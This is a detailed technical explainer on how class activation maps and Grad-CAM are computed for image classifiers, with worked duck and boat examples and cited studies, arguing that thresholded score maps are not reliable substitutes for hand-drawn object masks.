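# Class activation maps and Grad-CAM: how they are computed and why thresholding them does not give ground-truth masks

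## What a classifier's score map is, and what a ground-truth mask is

Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM show which parts of an image contribute to a classifier's score for a class. Both produce a score map, a coarse grid with one number per image location. Software usually stretches this grid over the image and colours it as a heatmap. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks with a particular arrangement of final layers. Grad-CAM uses gradients to extend the idea to a wider range of networks.

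A ground-truth mask records whether each pixel belongs to the object. People draw or check it by hand, which is slow, whereas any trained classifier can produce a score map with little extra work. People therefore often threshold the score map and use the result in place of a ground-truth mask. To understand what goes wrong, it helps to know how a classifier computes its score.

### From pixels to a class score

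A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter, often three cells wide, slides over the grid, multiplies the numbers under it by weights learned in training, and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then usually replaces negative results with zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map or channel, whose entries (activations) are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters, and the filters of the next layer run across all the resulting feature maps at once, so later layers can respond to larger structures, such as a wheel or a row of windows.

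The grids shrink along the way because some layers move their filter two cells at a time instead of one, a step size called the stride. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list a total stride of 32 pixels for all twelve classifiers in their comparison, including ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in many studies of score maps. An input 224 pixels wide therefore leaves a 7×7 grid at the last convolutional layer, with each of the 49 cells standing for a square of 1,024 pixels. Zhou and colleagues removed late layers from several networks to get finer grids of 13×13 or 14×14, and found that localisation improved. Vision transformers, a newer family of networks that cut the image into square patches, are no sharper. The one in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) also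 has a 14×14 grid, and even those cells are far wider than a ship's mast.

In the networks CAM was designed for, global average pooling (GAP) comes next. It replaces each feature map with its mean over all cells, which discards position. The classifier multiplies each mean by its weight for the class "boat" and adds up the products to get the boat logit. Each class has its own weights and logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

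Averaging and weighting are both linear, so they can be done in either order. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses this to rewrite the logit as the mean of 49 cell scores, each a weighted sum of the feature maps at that cell. The grid of these scores is essentially the class activation map.

### What a cell draws on, and what a gradient measures

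Each cell's value can depend on an area of the input much larger than the cell's own 32-pixel square. This area is called its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim compute its width by working backwards from a single cell. In a layer with filter width k and stride s, r neighbouring cells depend on s·r + (k − s) cells of the layer before. For example, if two layers have filters three cells wide, the first with stride two and the second with stride one, then one output cell depends on three cells in between, and those depend on 2·3 + (3 − 2) = 7 cells of the input. Over the whole of ResNet-50 the width grows to 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so the value of a cell over open water can depend on pixels in the hull.

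A cell beside an object usually carries less evidence of it than a cell on the object does. Pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field have many more paths through the layers to the output than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve with distance from the centre. In a network they trained to segment street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, but after training the part with appreciable influence was only about 150 pixels across. A cell's position is therefore a decent hint about where its evidence came from, but it doesn't establish the source.

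Grad-CAM also uses gradients. The gradient of the boat logit with respect to one activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that activation changes slightly and the other activations in its layer stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. If the gradient is negative, raising the activation slightly lowers the logit. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all these gradients in one backward pass from the logit.

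A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the logit rises with a "water" activation up to some level and then levels off. On the flat part the gradient is zero, yet erasing all the water would still lower the score. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, call the gradient signal correlational rather than causal. That is a fair warning about removing a whole region, which is what most readers of a heatmap have in mind, but it is too harsh for very small changes, where the gradient is the effect on the logit.

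### Masks, boxes and overlap

A mask is a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel of the object and a 0 everywhere else. A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around the object. It is quicker to draw, but it can include a lot of background, such as the sky around a sailing boat.

The term "ground truth" slightly overstates the certainty of a mask, because people draw masks and they differ on where the outlines go. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared the outlines that two groups of radiologists drew of the same findings under the same instructions. Over 1,294 shared cases, one group's mask had 0.68 times the area of the other's in the median case. Annotators should disagree less about boats, because a hull has sharper edges than a shadow on a lung, but they still have to decide whether the rigging is part of the boat.

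Three numbers describe how well a proposed region fits a mask:

- Precision is the share of the region that lies on the object.
- Recall is the share of the object that the region covers.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together.

Medical papers often call them positive predictive value, sensitivity and the Jaccard index. For a small calculation, let a boat fill exactly four cells of the 7×7 grid, and let the region consist of three of those cells plus three cells of water underneath. The overlap is three cells. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Together the region and the boat cover 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 cells, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 0.43. Two other regions for the same boat show how the numbers come apart:

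| Region | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three boat cells and three water cells | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| The bow alone (one boat cell) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The whole image (49 cells) | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

IoU falls both when a predicted mask extends beyond the object and when it misses part of it, so the score alone doesn't show which error occurred. It is also computed pixel by pixel, so in a harbour scene, one well-outlined ferry can keep the score high even if several dinghies are missed. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, warns that people often treat finding objects as labelling pixels, and then choose measures that ignore whether every object was found.

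### One boat, three questions

For example, a classifier returns a high boat logit for a photograph of a white boat with water below it and sky above.

The ground-truth mask locates the boat by marking which pixels belong to it, and it would be the same if the classifier did not exist.

The question of network evidence is which pixels the boat logit depends on, and we can test this by changing pixels and recomputing the logit. If the logit drops sharply when the water is painted grey, the network was probably using the water. We can't be certain, because a photograph with a grey slab in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the slab itself may have partly caused the drop. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that the outcome of such a test can change with what replaces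 the removed pixels.

Which pixels a heatmap colours depends on the formula used to compute it from the network's internal numbers. Two formulas can give different maps for the same network and photograph, even though those internal numbers are the same.

Localisation is the displayed map's agreement with the object's annotated position, and faithfulness is its agreement with the network evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard for faithfulness, requiring the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. If the network uses the water, no map of it can do well on both measures, because a faithful map has to colour the water and a well-localised map has to leave it blank. Using heatmaps from a method other than CAM, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) found that an older kind of classifier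 did rely mostly on the water, while a deep network of broadly similar accuracy relied on the boat.

A classifier can also be accurate even when its map peaks outside the object. Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI slices. It was right 93.6% of the time, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only 27% of cases. The network may have used other tissue, or the map may have shown the evidence in the wrong place, and these two figures are not enough to tell which.

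Changing a map can improve localisation while making the map less faithful to the classifier. Qiu multiplied the CAM of a chest X-ray classifier by a second map, which scored how unusual each patch looked compared with the same patch in other people's X-rays. The second map came from a network trained without disease labels. Under the usual rule of drawing a box around the largest highlighted blob, the combined map reached an IoU of at least 0.1 in 60% of cases, averaged over the findings, against 48% for CAM alone. Qiu then covered small squares of each image in turn and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The combined map matched those changes less well than CAM did, with a rank correlation of 0.15 against 0.22. The gain in overlap disappeared under other rules for drawing the box, but the loss of faithfulness appeared in all three networks Qiu tried. This loss would be expected,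 because the second map does not depend on the classifier.

### Why training does not force the answers together

An image-level label indicates that a boat is present somewhere in the image. During training, the loss compares this label with the class probabilities, which depend only on the logits. Choe and colleagues point out that training therefore supervises the mean of the cell scores but not the individual scores. For example, the loss is the same whether a boat logit of 2 comes from a score of 24.5 on each of the four boat cells and zero elsewhere, 24.5 on each of four water cells and zero elsewhere, or 2 on all 49 cells.

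The cells' scores are more constrained than this arithmetic suggests, because the same filters have to work on every training image. In practice, the scores depend on which patterns predict the label across the whole training set, and something that always appears with the object predicts the label very well. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) give the example of trains and tracks in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*. If the two always appear together, labels for whole images do not contain the information needed to tell them apart.

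Choe and colleagues show that thresholding can fail even when the learner knows exactly how strongly each kind of patch predicts the class. Their example is a duck on a lake, adapted here to a boat with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of all patches of open water come from boat photographs, but only 40% of patches showing a thin upright pole do, because lamp posts look much like masts. An ideal score map then gives water 0.6 and the mast 0.4. A threshold of 0.4 or lower includes the water along with the mast, and any higher threshold loses the mast. Choe and colleagues prove that a threshold that recovers the object perfectly exists only if every part of the object predicts the class at least as strongly as every part of the background does. Changing the data could help, since adding many photographs of empty water, labelled as containing no boat, would lower the score for water.

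The score map and the ground-truth mask often overlap a good deal. Zhou and colleagues reached a localisation error of 37.1% on a standard benchmark with a network trained without bounding boxes, against 34.2% for an older network trained with them. The error is the share of images for which none of a handful of guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. Results like this led people to treat the maps as object detectors. But the results carry over to a new collection of photographs only to the extent that the objects there also predict the labels better than their surroundings do.

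### Who uses the maps

Some users want to check what a model relied on. In pathology, for instance, a heatmap over a tissue slide may accompany a predicted tumour grade. A user might approve the model because the heatmap highlights the tumour, when the score depends on something else, such as a staining artefact. Innani and colleagues therefore separate the test of whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction from the test of whether the region makes sense to a pathologist, and a map can pass either test and fail the other.

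Others want to locate objects without paying for boxes or masks, which cost far more than image labels. Weakly supervised localisation tries to do this by training on the labels alone. An unfaithful map is acceptable for this purpose if it lands on the object. But the map may get the object's extent wrong, for example by covering only a boat's bow or by including its wake.

A third group turns thresholded maps into pseudo-masks and trains a segmentation network on them as though a person had drawn them. If the pseudo-masks include water whenever there is a boat, the network is likely to learn to label water as boat in other images too. Checking its output against held-out labels will miss this error if those labels came from the same maps. Boats are known to be difficult for segmentation from image labels. *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation* (2019) reports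 that, for this class, one such method labelled almost 70% of background pixels as boat.

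## Computing a class activation map

CAM depends on global average pooling, which Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) originally proposed in *Network In Network* to reduce overfitting, where a network does much better on its training images than on new ones. Classifiers of the time usually ended in fully connected layers, which tend to overfit because each output has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. Lin and colleagues instead had the last convolutional layer produce one feature map per class, and used the mean of each map as that class's score. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, this gave a test error of 10.41%. Replacing the pooling with a fully connected layer gave 11.59%, or 10.88% with an extra safeguard against overfitting.

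Lin and colleagues said each map could be interpreted as a confidence map for its class. Zhou and colleagues extended this idea to networks whose last feature maps don't correspond one-to-one with classes, and measured how well the resulting maps locate objects.

### From pooled features to a map

Write f_k(x,y) for the activation of channel k at the cell in column x and row y. Zhou and colleagues pool each channel into a single number, where Σ_xy means a sum over all cells:

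F_k = Σ_xy f_k(x,y)

The last layer of the classifier has a weight w_k^c for each pair of channel k and class c. The logit of class c is the weighted sum of the pooled channels:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

Substituting the first formula into the second gives a double sum, and the order of the two sums can be exchanged:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_xy f_k(x,y) = Σ_xy Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)

The exchange works because a weight is the same at every cell. Each product of a weight and an activation appears exactly once on both sides, and only the order of addition differs. The inner sum on the right has one value per cell, and these values are the class activation map:

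M_c(x,y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)

It follows that S_c = Σ_xy M_c(x,y), so the map adds up to the logit.

Zhou and colleagues describe the pooling as an average but write it as a sum. Others, including *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), divide by the number of cells, which makes the logit the mean of the map. The two conventions differ by a factor of 49 on a 7×7 grid. The pattern of the map is the same, but anyone checking an implementation needs to know which convention the network uses. The calculations below use the mean.

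Many classifiers also add a constant, called the bias, to each logit. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) keeps the bias and adds it to every cell, so the mean of the cells still equals the logit. A positive bias then raises the whole map, including cells where no channel is active.

A network can compute class activation maps during classification instead of in a separate step afterwards. *Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) moves the last layer in front of the pooling, as a convolution with a filter one cell wide. This filter combines the channels at each cell separately. The network then produces the maps of all classes on the way to its logits, which do not change. Enlarging a map to the size of the photograph makes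 it look smoother but adds no information about where the object is.

### A duck in nine cells

For example, suppose a 3×3 grid has sky in the top row, a duck in the middle row (tail, body and head, from left to right) and water in the bottom row. Channel 1 responds to duck-like shapes, with an activation of 4 on the head and 1 on the body. Channel 2 responds to ripples, with an activation of 3 on each water cell. All other activations are zero. The class "duck" has weight 2 on channel 1 and weight 1 on channel 2, with no bias.

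The classifier first pools each channel to its mean, which is (4 + 1)/9 = 5/9 for channel 1 and (3 + 3 + 3)/9 = 1 for channel 2. The duck logit is therefore 2 · 5/9 + 1 · 1 = 19/9, or about 2.11.

CAM applies the weights at each cell instead. The head gets 2 · 4 = 8, the body 2 · 1 = 2, and each water cell 1 · 3 = 3:

| Row | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck | 0 (tail) | 2 (body) | 8 (head) |
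| Water | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These nine numbers add up to 19, and their mean is 19/9, as it should be. The head has by far the highest value, but the three water cells together contribute 9 of the 19 points, one more than the head. A viewer would probably still conclude that the network recognised the duck by its head. The tail contributes nothing, and every water cell scores higher than the body, so any threshold low enough to keep the body will also keep all three water cells.

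### What adding up to the logit guarantees

Because of this identity, the map accounts for the whole logit. If the duck logit is high, some cells must have high scores, and the map shows which ones. A heatmap method without such an identity could leave out part of the score, or colour cells that contributed nothing to it. The identity only rearranges a sum, so it holds no matter how well the network was trained.

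The map divides the score among grid cells, but most users want to know about pixels. Because receptive fields are wide, the head cell's 8 points may come partly from the water or the sky. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from cells to pixels a "huge leap of trust", but defends it by arguing that convolutional networks preserve local information. The strength of this defence depends on the network. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a receptive field 212 pixels wide for the older VGG-16 and 1,027 pixels wide for ResNet-101, which is more than four times the width of a 224-pixel input.

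The maps are useful mainly because only part of each unit's theoretical receptive field has appreciable influence on the unit. Luo and colleagues show that in a simple stack of n identical layers, this part widens in proportion to the square root of n, while the theoretical field widens in proportion to n. Training can also widen it, and did so by about half in their network for street scenes.

A wide field of view can hurt localisation in practice. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Seed, Expand and Constrain*, trained a segmentation network from image labels and rough hints about where the objects were. Without the hints, the network matched the overall statistics of the labels fairly well but put the objects in the wrong places. They blame its field of view, which at 378 pixels was wider than the 321-pixel input, so an object anywhere in the image could influence most of the cell scores.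 Narrowing the field to 211 pixels made the full method clearly worse. A network with a narrow field of view often fails to recognise what is in the image.

In the duck grid, channel 2 might respond to ripples anywhere, or only to ripples with a duck above them. In the second case, the 3 points in each water cell depend partly on the duck's pixels. The map is the same in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by changing the image. Karjauv's occlusion tests suggest that this kind of dependence on pixels outside a cell is common in networks that use attention.

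The duck logit also does not determine the prediction by itself, because the softmax probability of "duck" depends on how far its logit exceeds the others. Suppose the network has one other class, "boat", with weight 0 on channel 1 and weight 1 on channel 2. The boat logit is then 1, the duck logit is 10/9 higher, and the softmax gives the duck a probability of about 75%. If both classes' weights on channel 2 are set to zero, both logits fall by 1 and the probability does not change. The two networks give identical probabilities for every photograph, but the first network's duck map has 9 points on the water and the second network's has none.

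Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, raise a simpler version of this objection. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but changes the displayed map if the software divides it by its highest value. Adding 3 to every cell of the duck map would lift the sky from 0 to 3/11 of the maximum. As they note, subtracting the lowest value before scaling fixes this. It doesn't fix the problem of the shared water weight, because that weight raises some cells and not others. Training usually penalizes large weights, which discourages adding the same amount to every class's weight, so real maps are probably less arbitrary than this example.

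The water adds to the duck logit but doesn't favour "duck" over "boat", so subtracting the boat map from the duck map would leave only the head and body. Subtraction doesn't always work this well on real networks. Kim and colleagues show an example with two kinds of bird that differ only in the head and wing, where the difference between the two classes' CAMs doesn't pick out either part.

The identity may also not hold for the displayed map. A cell's score can be negative, which lowers the logit, but common software replaces negative values with zero before colouring the map. Kim and colleagues point out that a zero in the displayed map therefore doesn't mean the classifier is insensitive to that place. The scaled values also don't add up to the class probability. Using the identity requires the raw values, including the negative ones.

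### The map as a classifier of patches

When the last layer is moved in front of the pooling, it gives each cell, which stands for a patch of the image, a score for every class. Each class's logit is then the average of its patch scores. Choe and colleagues use this to describe CAM as multiple-instance learning, a kind of training in which labels apply to groups of examples, called bags, rather than to individual examples. Here the photograph is the bag and the patches are the examples.

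In the usual form of multiple-instance learning, a bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive. This rule would suit duck photographs, since one duck is enough to justify the label. Averaging instead makes the logit depend on how much of the image scores highly. If the nine cells of the duck grid sit in a 7×7 grid whose other 40 cells score zero, the duck is as recognisable as before, but its logit falls from 19/9 to 19/49, or about 0.39, and another class may now have a higher logit.

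Karjauv looked for this kind of dilution on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. A ResNet-50 gave the right class for 7.2% of the images. When Karjauv applied its last layer to each cell separately, the right class scored highest in at least one cell for 38.9% of them. The second test is much more lenient because a 7×7 grid gives the network 49 chances to be right. Some of the extra hits must be luck, but averaging seems to hide a fair amount of correct local evidence.

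Karjauv used artificial images to test whether training on averages teaches the network to score patches correctly. Each image had three to five geometric symbols on a plain background, and the training label named one of them at random. No classifier can predict which symbol the label will name, so the best possible accuracy is about 26%, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached roughly that. But in 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol, the highest-scoring class matched a symbol in the cell. Image labels can evidently teach a network where things are. However, the backgrounds in this test carried no information about the label, unlike the water in photographs of ducks.

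The patch reading is exact only when a single linear layer follows the pooling. If the classifier ends in several layers with ReLUs between them, one can still apply those layers to each cell, but the average of the results no longer equals the logit. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with each kind of ending on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The nonlinear ending raised accuracy from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells where the correct class scored highest fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv tentatively suggests that the nonlinear layers rely on combinations of features that exist only after pooling. For instance, a head in one cell and a tail in another could together indicate a duck, although neither cell would be enough alone.

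CAM also works for vision transformers that average their patch activations before a linear layer. The formula is the same, with one activation vector per patch. But these networks exchange information between distant patches at many layers, so attributing a patch's activation to the pixels at its location is even less reliable than in a convolutional network.

### The original tests

Zhou and colleagues modified three classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet. They replaced the fully connected layers and some of the later convolutional layers with a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a final linear layer. They then trained the modified networks further on the 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet challenge.

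Zhou and colleagues report that modifying a network to produce class activation maps lowers its classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. This matches the change in top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if none of the network's five best guesses is right. Top-5 error rose from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGGnet and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. The error of the single best guess rose more, by 2.2 and 3.1 points. For AlexNet it rose by 8.5 points, and Zhou and colleagues reduced this loss by adding two convolutional layers.

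To measure localisation, they drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's highest value, and did so for each of the five best guesses. The errors on the validation images were:

| Network | Top-5 classification error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, original (7×7 grid) | 11.3% | 49.3% |
| GoogLeNet, modified (14×14 grid) | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| GoogLeNet, modified, with max pooling | 13.9% | 45.3% |
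| VGGnet, modified | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| AlexNet, modified, with two extra layers | 20.9% | 49.5% |

The original GoogLeNet classifies better than the modified one but localises worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the original's coarser grid. The modified GoogLeNet has a localisation error of 43%, and a wrong class can account for only about 13 points of that. In the remaining 30% or so of images, the network's predictions included the right class but the box did not fit the object.

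On the separate test images, the modified GoogLeNet had an error of 42.9%. Zhou and colleagues then changed their five guesses to a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. This lowered the error to the 37.1% mentioned earlier, an improvement of nearly 6 points with no change to the maps. The box-trained network with an error of 34.2% was AlexNet, which was old and comparatively weak by then. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%, which is a fairer comparison for measuring how much training without boxes increases the error.

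In photographs of 200 bird species, the box from the map reached an IoU of at least 0.5 with the human-drawn box for 41.0% of the birds, against 5.5% by chance. Although most of the boxes fell short of that threshold, cropping the photographs to them raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%. Cropping to the human-drawn boxes raised it to 70.5%.

### Why averaging does not ensure full coverage

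Earlier work on locating objects from image labels used global max pooling, which takes the highest cell of each map as the class score. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging should be better at finding the whole object. Once the network has recognised an animal's head, recognising the body as well raises the average but not the maximum, so averaging rewards the network for finding all the parts that help to identify the class.

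Their results are consistent with this, but the effect is small. The top-5 localisation error was 2.3 points lower with average pooling than with max pooling, and up to 0.7 points of that could be due to average pooling's slightly better classification.

The argument also leaves out the background. When the logit is an average of nine cells, raising any cell by 1 raises the logit by 1/9, whether the cell shows duck, water or sky. For this reason, *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) predicts that averaging will highlight an object's full body and some background that is near it or often appears with it.

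Averaging also doesn't force the network to find every part. The duck logit would rise by 1 if the tail's score went from 0 to 9 or if the head's went from 8 to 17. A cell's score has no upper limit, so a high enough score on the head can make up for a zero on the tail. No channel in the example fires on the tail, so changing the last layer's weights can't raise the tail's score. An earlier layer would have to learn to detect tails. This becomes less likely as the classifier improves, because the gradient that raises the duck logit is proportional to one minus the duck's probability. Once the head and the water have brought that probability to 99%, the gradient is a hundredth of its maximum.

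Choe and colleagues describe CAM as concentrating on the most distinctive parts of an object, whereas Kolesnikov and Lampert found that average pooling makes objects too large. The two accounts may differ because the methods average different quantities. Kolesnikov and Lampert averaged probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so a map's average can be close to 1 only if nearly all of its cells are assigned to the object. CAM averages scores with no upper limit, so a few very high scores are enough to make the average high.

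Kolesnikov and Lampert got better masks from a compromise between average and max pooling. They sorted the cells from highest to lowest score and gave each one slightly less weight than the one before, so that the top tenth of the cells carried about half the total weight. To choose the weights, they had to assume roughly how much of an image an object fills, which image labels do not specify.

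## Computing a Grad-CAM map

CAM takes its channel weights from the classifier's last layer. This works only if the network averages each channel and computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Many classifiers end differently. VGG-16, for example, has several fully connected layers after the last feature maps. The ReLUs between these layers make the effect of one cell depend on the others, so the network has no single weight for channel k and the class "duck". Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers and retrained the network, but this isn't an option for a network that captions images or answers questions about them, because pooling and one linear layer can't do what its later layers do.

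*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the weights from gradients. This requires no retraining, so the classifier keeps its accuracy.

### The procedure

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps f_k of one convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class c and take its logit S_c.
3. Backpropagate from S_c to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient ∂S_c/∂f_k(x,y) for every channel and cell.
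4. Average each channel's gradients over its Z cells to get the channel's weight: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_xy ∂S_c/∂f_k(x,y)
5. Add up the weighted feature maps at each cell: G_c(x,y) = Σ_k α_k^c f_k(x,y)
6. Apply a ReLU to these totals.
7. Divide the map by its highest value and enlarge it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.

Computing a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), computing the maps for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a ResNet-50 took 30 minutes. A method developed after Grad-CAM, which runs the network once per channel, took over 32 hours.

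Selvaraju and colleagues describe α_k^c as a partial linearization, or straight-line approximation, of the layers after the chosen one. Like any gradient, it can miss evidence whose effect has levelled off. Let F_1 and F_2 be the means of the duck-shape and ripple channels, and suppose the duck logit were 2F_1 plus the smaller of F_2 and 0.5, a rule that a network can build from ReLUs. In the duck grid F_2 is 1, above the 0.5 cap, so the ripple channel's weight is zero and the map is blank over the water. Yet erasing all the ripples would lower the logit from about 1.61 to 1.11. So the cells of a Grad-CAM map, unlike those of a CAM, don't have to account for the whole logit.

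### Why it equals CAM where CAM applies

Now suppose that the network does end in global average pooling and one linear layer:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_xy f_k(x,y) + b_c

Raising one activation f_k(x,y) by a small amount ε raises the channel's mean by ε/Z and the logit by w_k^c · ε/Z. The gradient is therefore w_k^c/Z at every cell of the channel. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so

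α_k^c = w_k^c/Z

Putting this into steps 5 and 6 gives

ReLU(G_c(x,y)) = ReLU(Σ_k (w_k^c/Z) f_k(x,y)) = (1/Z) · ReLU(M_c(x,y))

When a network ends in global average pooling followed by a linear layer, its Grad-CAM map is the class activation map with negative values set to zero and the rest divided by the number of cells. Averaging the gradients loses no information in this case because each channel's gradient is the same in every cell. With other final layers, the gradients can differ between cells, and averaging them then introduces errors.

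In the duck grid, Z is 9 and the duck weights are 2 and 1, so α is 2/9 for the duck-shape channel and 1/9 for the ripple channel:

| Cell | CAM | Grad-CAM | Either map, divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 · 4 = 8 | 2/9 · 4 = 8/9 | 1 |
| Body | 2 · 1 = 2 | 2/9 · 1 = 2/9 | 0.25 |
| Each water cell | 1 · 3 = 3 | 1/9 · 3 = 3/9 | 0.375 |
| Tail and sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias b_c has no effect on the gradients, so it drops out. The main text of the 2016 paper gives α_k^c = w_k^c without the factor 1/Z, while the appendix includes it. The equation without the factor is correct for a network that sums over the cells instead of averaging, and dividing the map by its maximum removes the difference. In the 2019 revision, Selvaraju and colleagues report that CAM and Grad-CAM have identical localisation errors of 60.09% (top-1) and 49.34% (top-5) on GoogLeNet, which already has the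 final layers that CAM needs.

### Choosing the layer and the class

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to features such as object parts and still preserve their positions. On a photograph of a tiger cat, the maps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. An early channel might respond to upright edges anywhere, including a duck's neck and the reeds behind it. Grad-CAM gives each channel only one weight for the whole image, so it cannot weight the neck differently from the reeds within that channel. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers and much more across the layers that shrink the grid.

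Even "the last layer" can be ambiguous. The convolutional part of a VGG network ends with a pooling step that reduces the grid from 14×14 to 7×7. Selvaraju and colleagues took the feature maps before this step, while Lerma and Lucas took them after it (*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, 2023).

Every class has a logit and therefore a map, even one that is not in the photograph. To study a prediction, the natural choice is the predicted class. Cai shows a tiger shark that a ResNet-18 mistook for a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" covered the shark's tail, whereas in correctly classified photographs it covered the whole body. A user might infer that the tail caused the mistake. Cai also warns against using the true label to judge how well a method explains a network, because a bad map may then be due to the classifier's error. For pseudo-masks,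 the true label is the better choice because the aim is to outline the labelled object, whatever the network predicted.

The target can be any output with a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues gave a question-answering network a picture of a fire hydrant and asked what colour the hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's lower part, the map for "yellow" its cap, and the map for "yellow and red" the whole hydrant.

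### Logit or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues backpropagate from the logit, but some software starts from the softmax probability p_c instead. Lerma and Lucas work out how the two choices differ. A class's probability rises with its own logit and falls with every other logit:

∂p_c/∂S_c = p_c(1 − p_c) and ∂p_c/∂S_j = −p_c p_j for every other class j

Cai uses this to show that, before the ReLU, the map computed from the probability is

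p_c Σ_{j≠c} p_j (G_c − G_j)

This formula subtracts the other classes' maps from the map for c, giving more weight to the more probable classes. With "duck" and "boat" as the only classes, it amounts to the earlier subtraction that removed the water from the duck map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Cai found that the logit map for "tiger cat" also covered the dog, while the probability map did not.

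The probability map fades when the target class's probability p_c is close to 1, because the other classes' probabilities p_j are then close to zero. For a photograph of an axolotl, a ResNet-18 gave the right class a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, and the logit map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. Using the log-probability only divides the gradients by p_c, which is the same for the whole image, so in exact arithmetic the normalised map doesn't change. Cai instead backpropagates from the sum of the logit and the log-probability. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities in general but accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of this fading.

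Logits have a different weakness, which the shared water weight illustrated earlier. Adding the same amount to every logit can change the map without changing the predictions. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas modified a VGG-19 so that it added ten times the total activation of the top-left cell to every logit. The probabilities stayed exactly the same, but the logit map for a football moved to the top-left corner, while the probability map stayed on the ball. The move to the corner is slightly odd, because with the averaging in step 4, the change should add 10/49 to every channel's weight on a 7×7 grid, which would brighten whichever cells have the most total activation. Their software may have kept a separate gradient for each cell.

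It is less clear how much this matters in networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) trained a second set of outputs that make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so adding a constant to all of them does change the predictions. Grad-CAM maps from these outputs located the object in 44.7% of ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, up from 37.0%, but the figure fell by just under a percentage point with ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. Shared additions to the logits are therefore probably not the main cause of bad maps in every network.

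### What the ReLU discards

Grad-CAM applies the ReLU to each cell's total, after adding up the channels. Suppose "boat" had weight −1 on duck-like shapes and 1 on ripples. Its CAM would be −4 on the duck's head, −1 on the body, 3 on each water cell and 0 in the sky. After the ReLU, the head and the sky would both be 0, although the head is strong evidence against a boat and the sky is no evidence either way.

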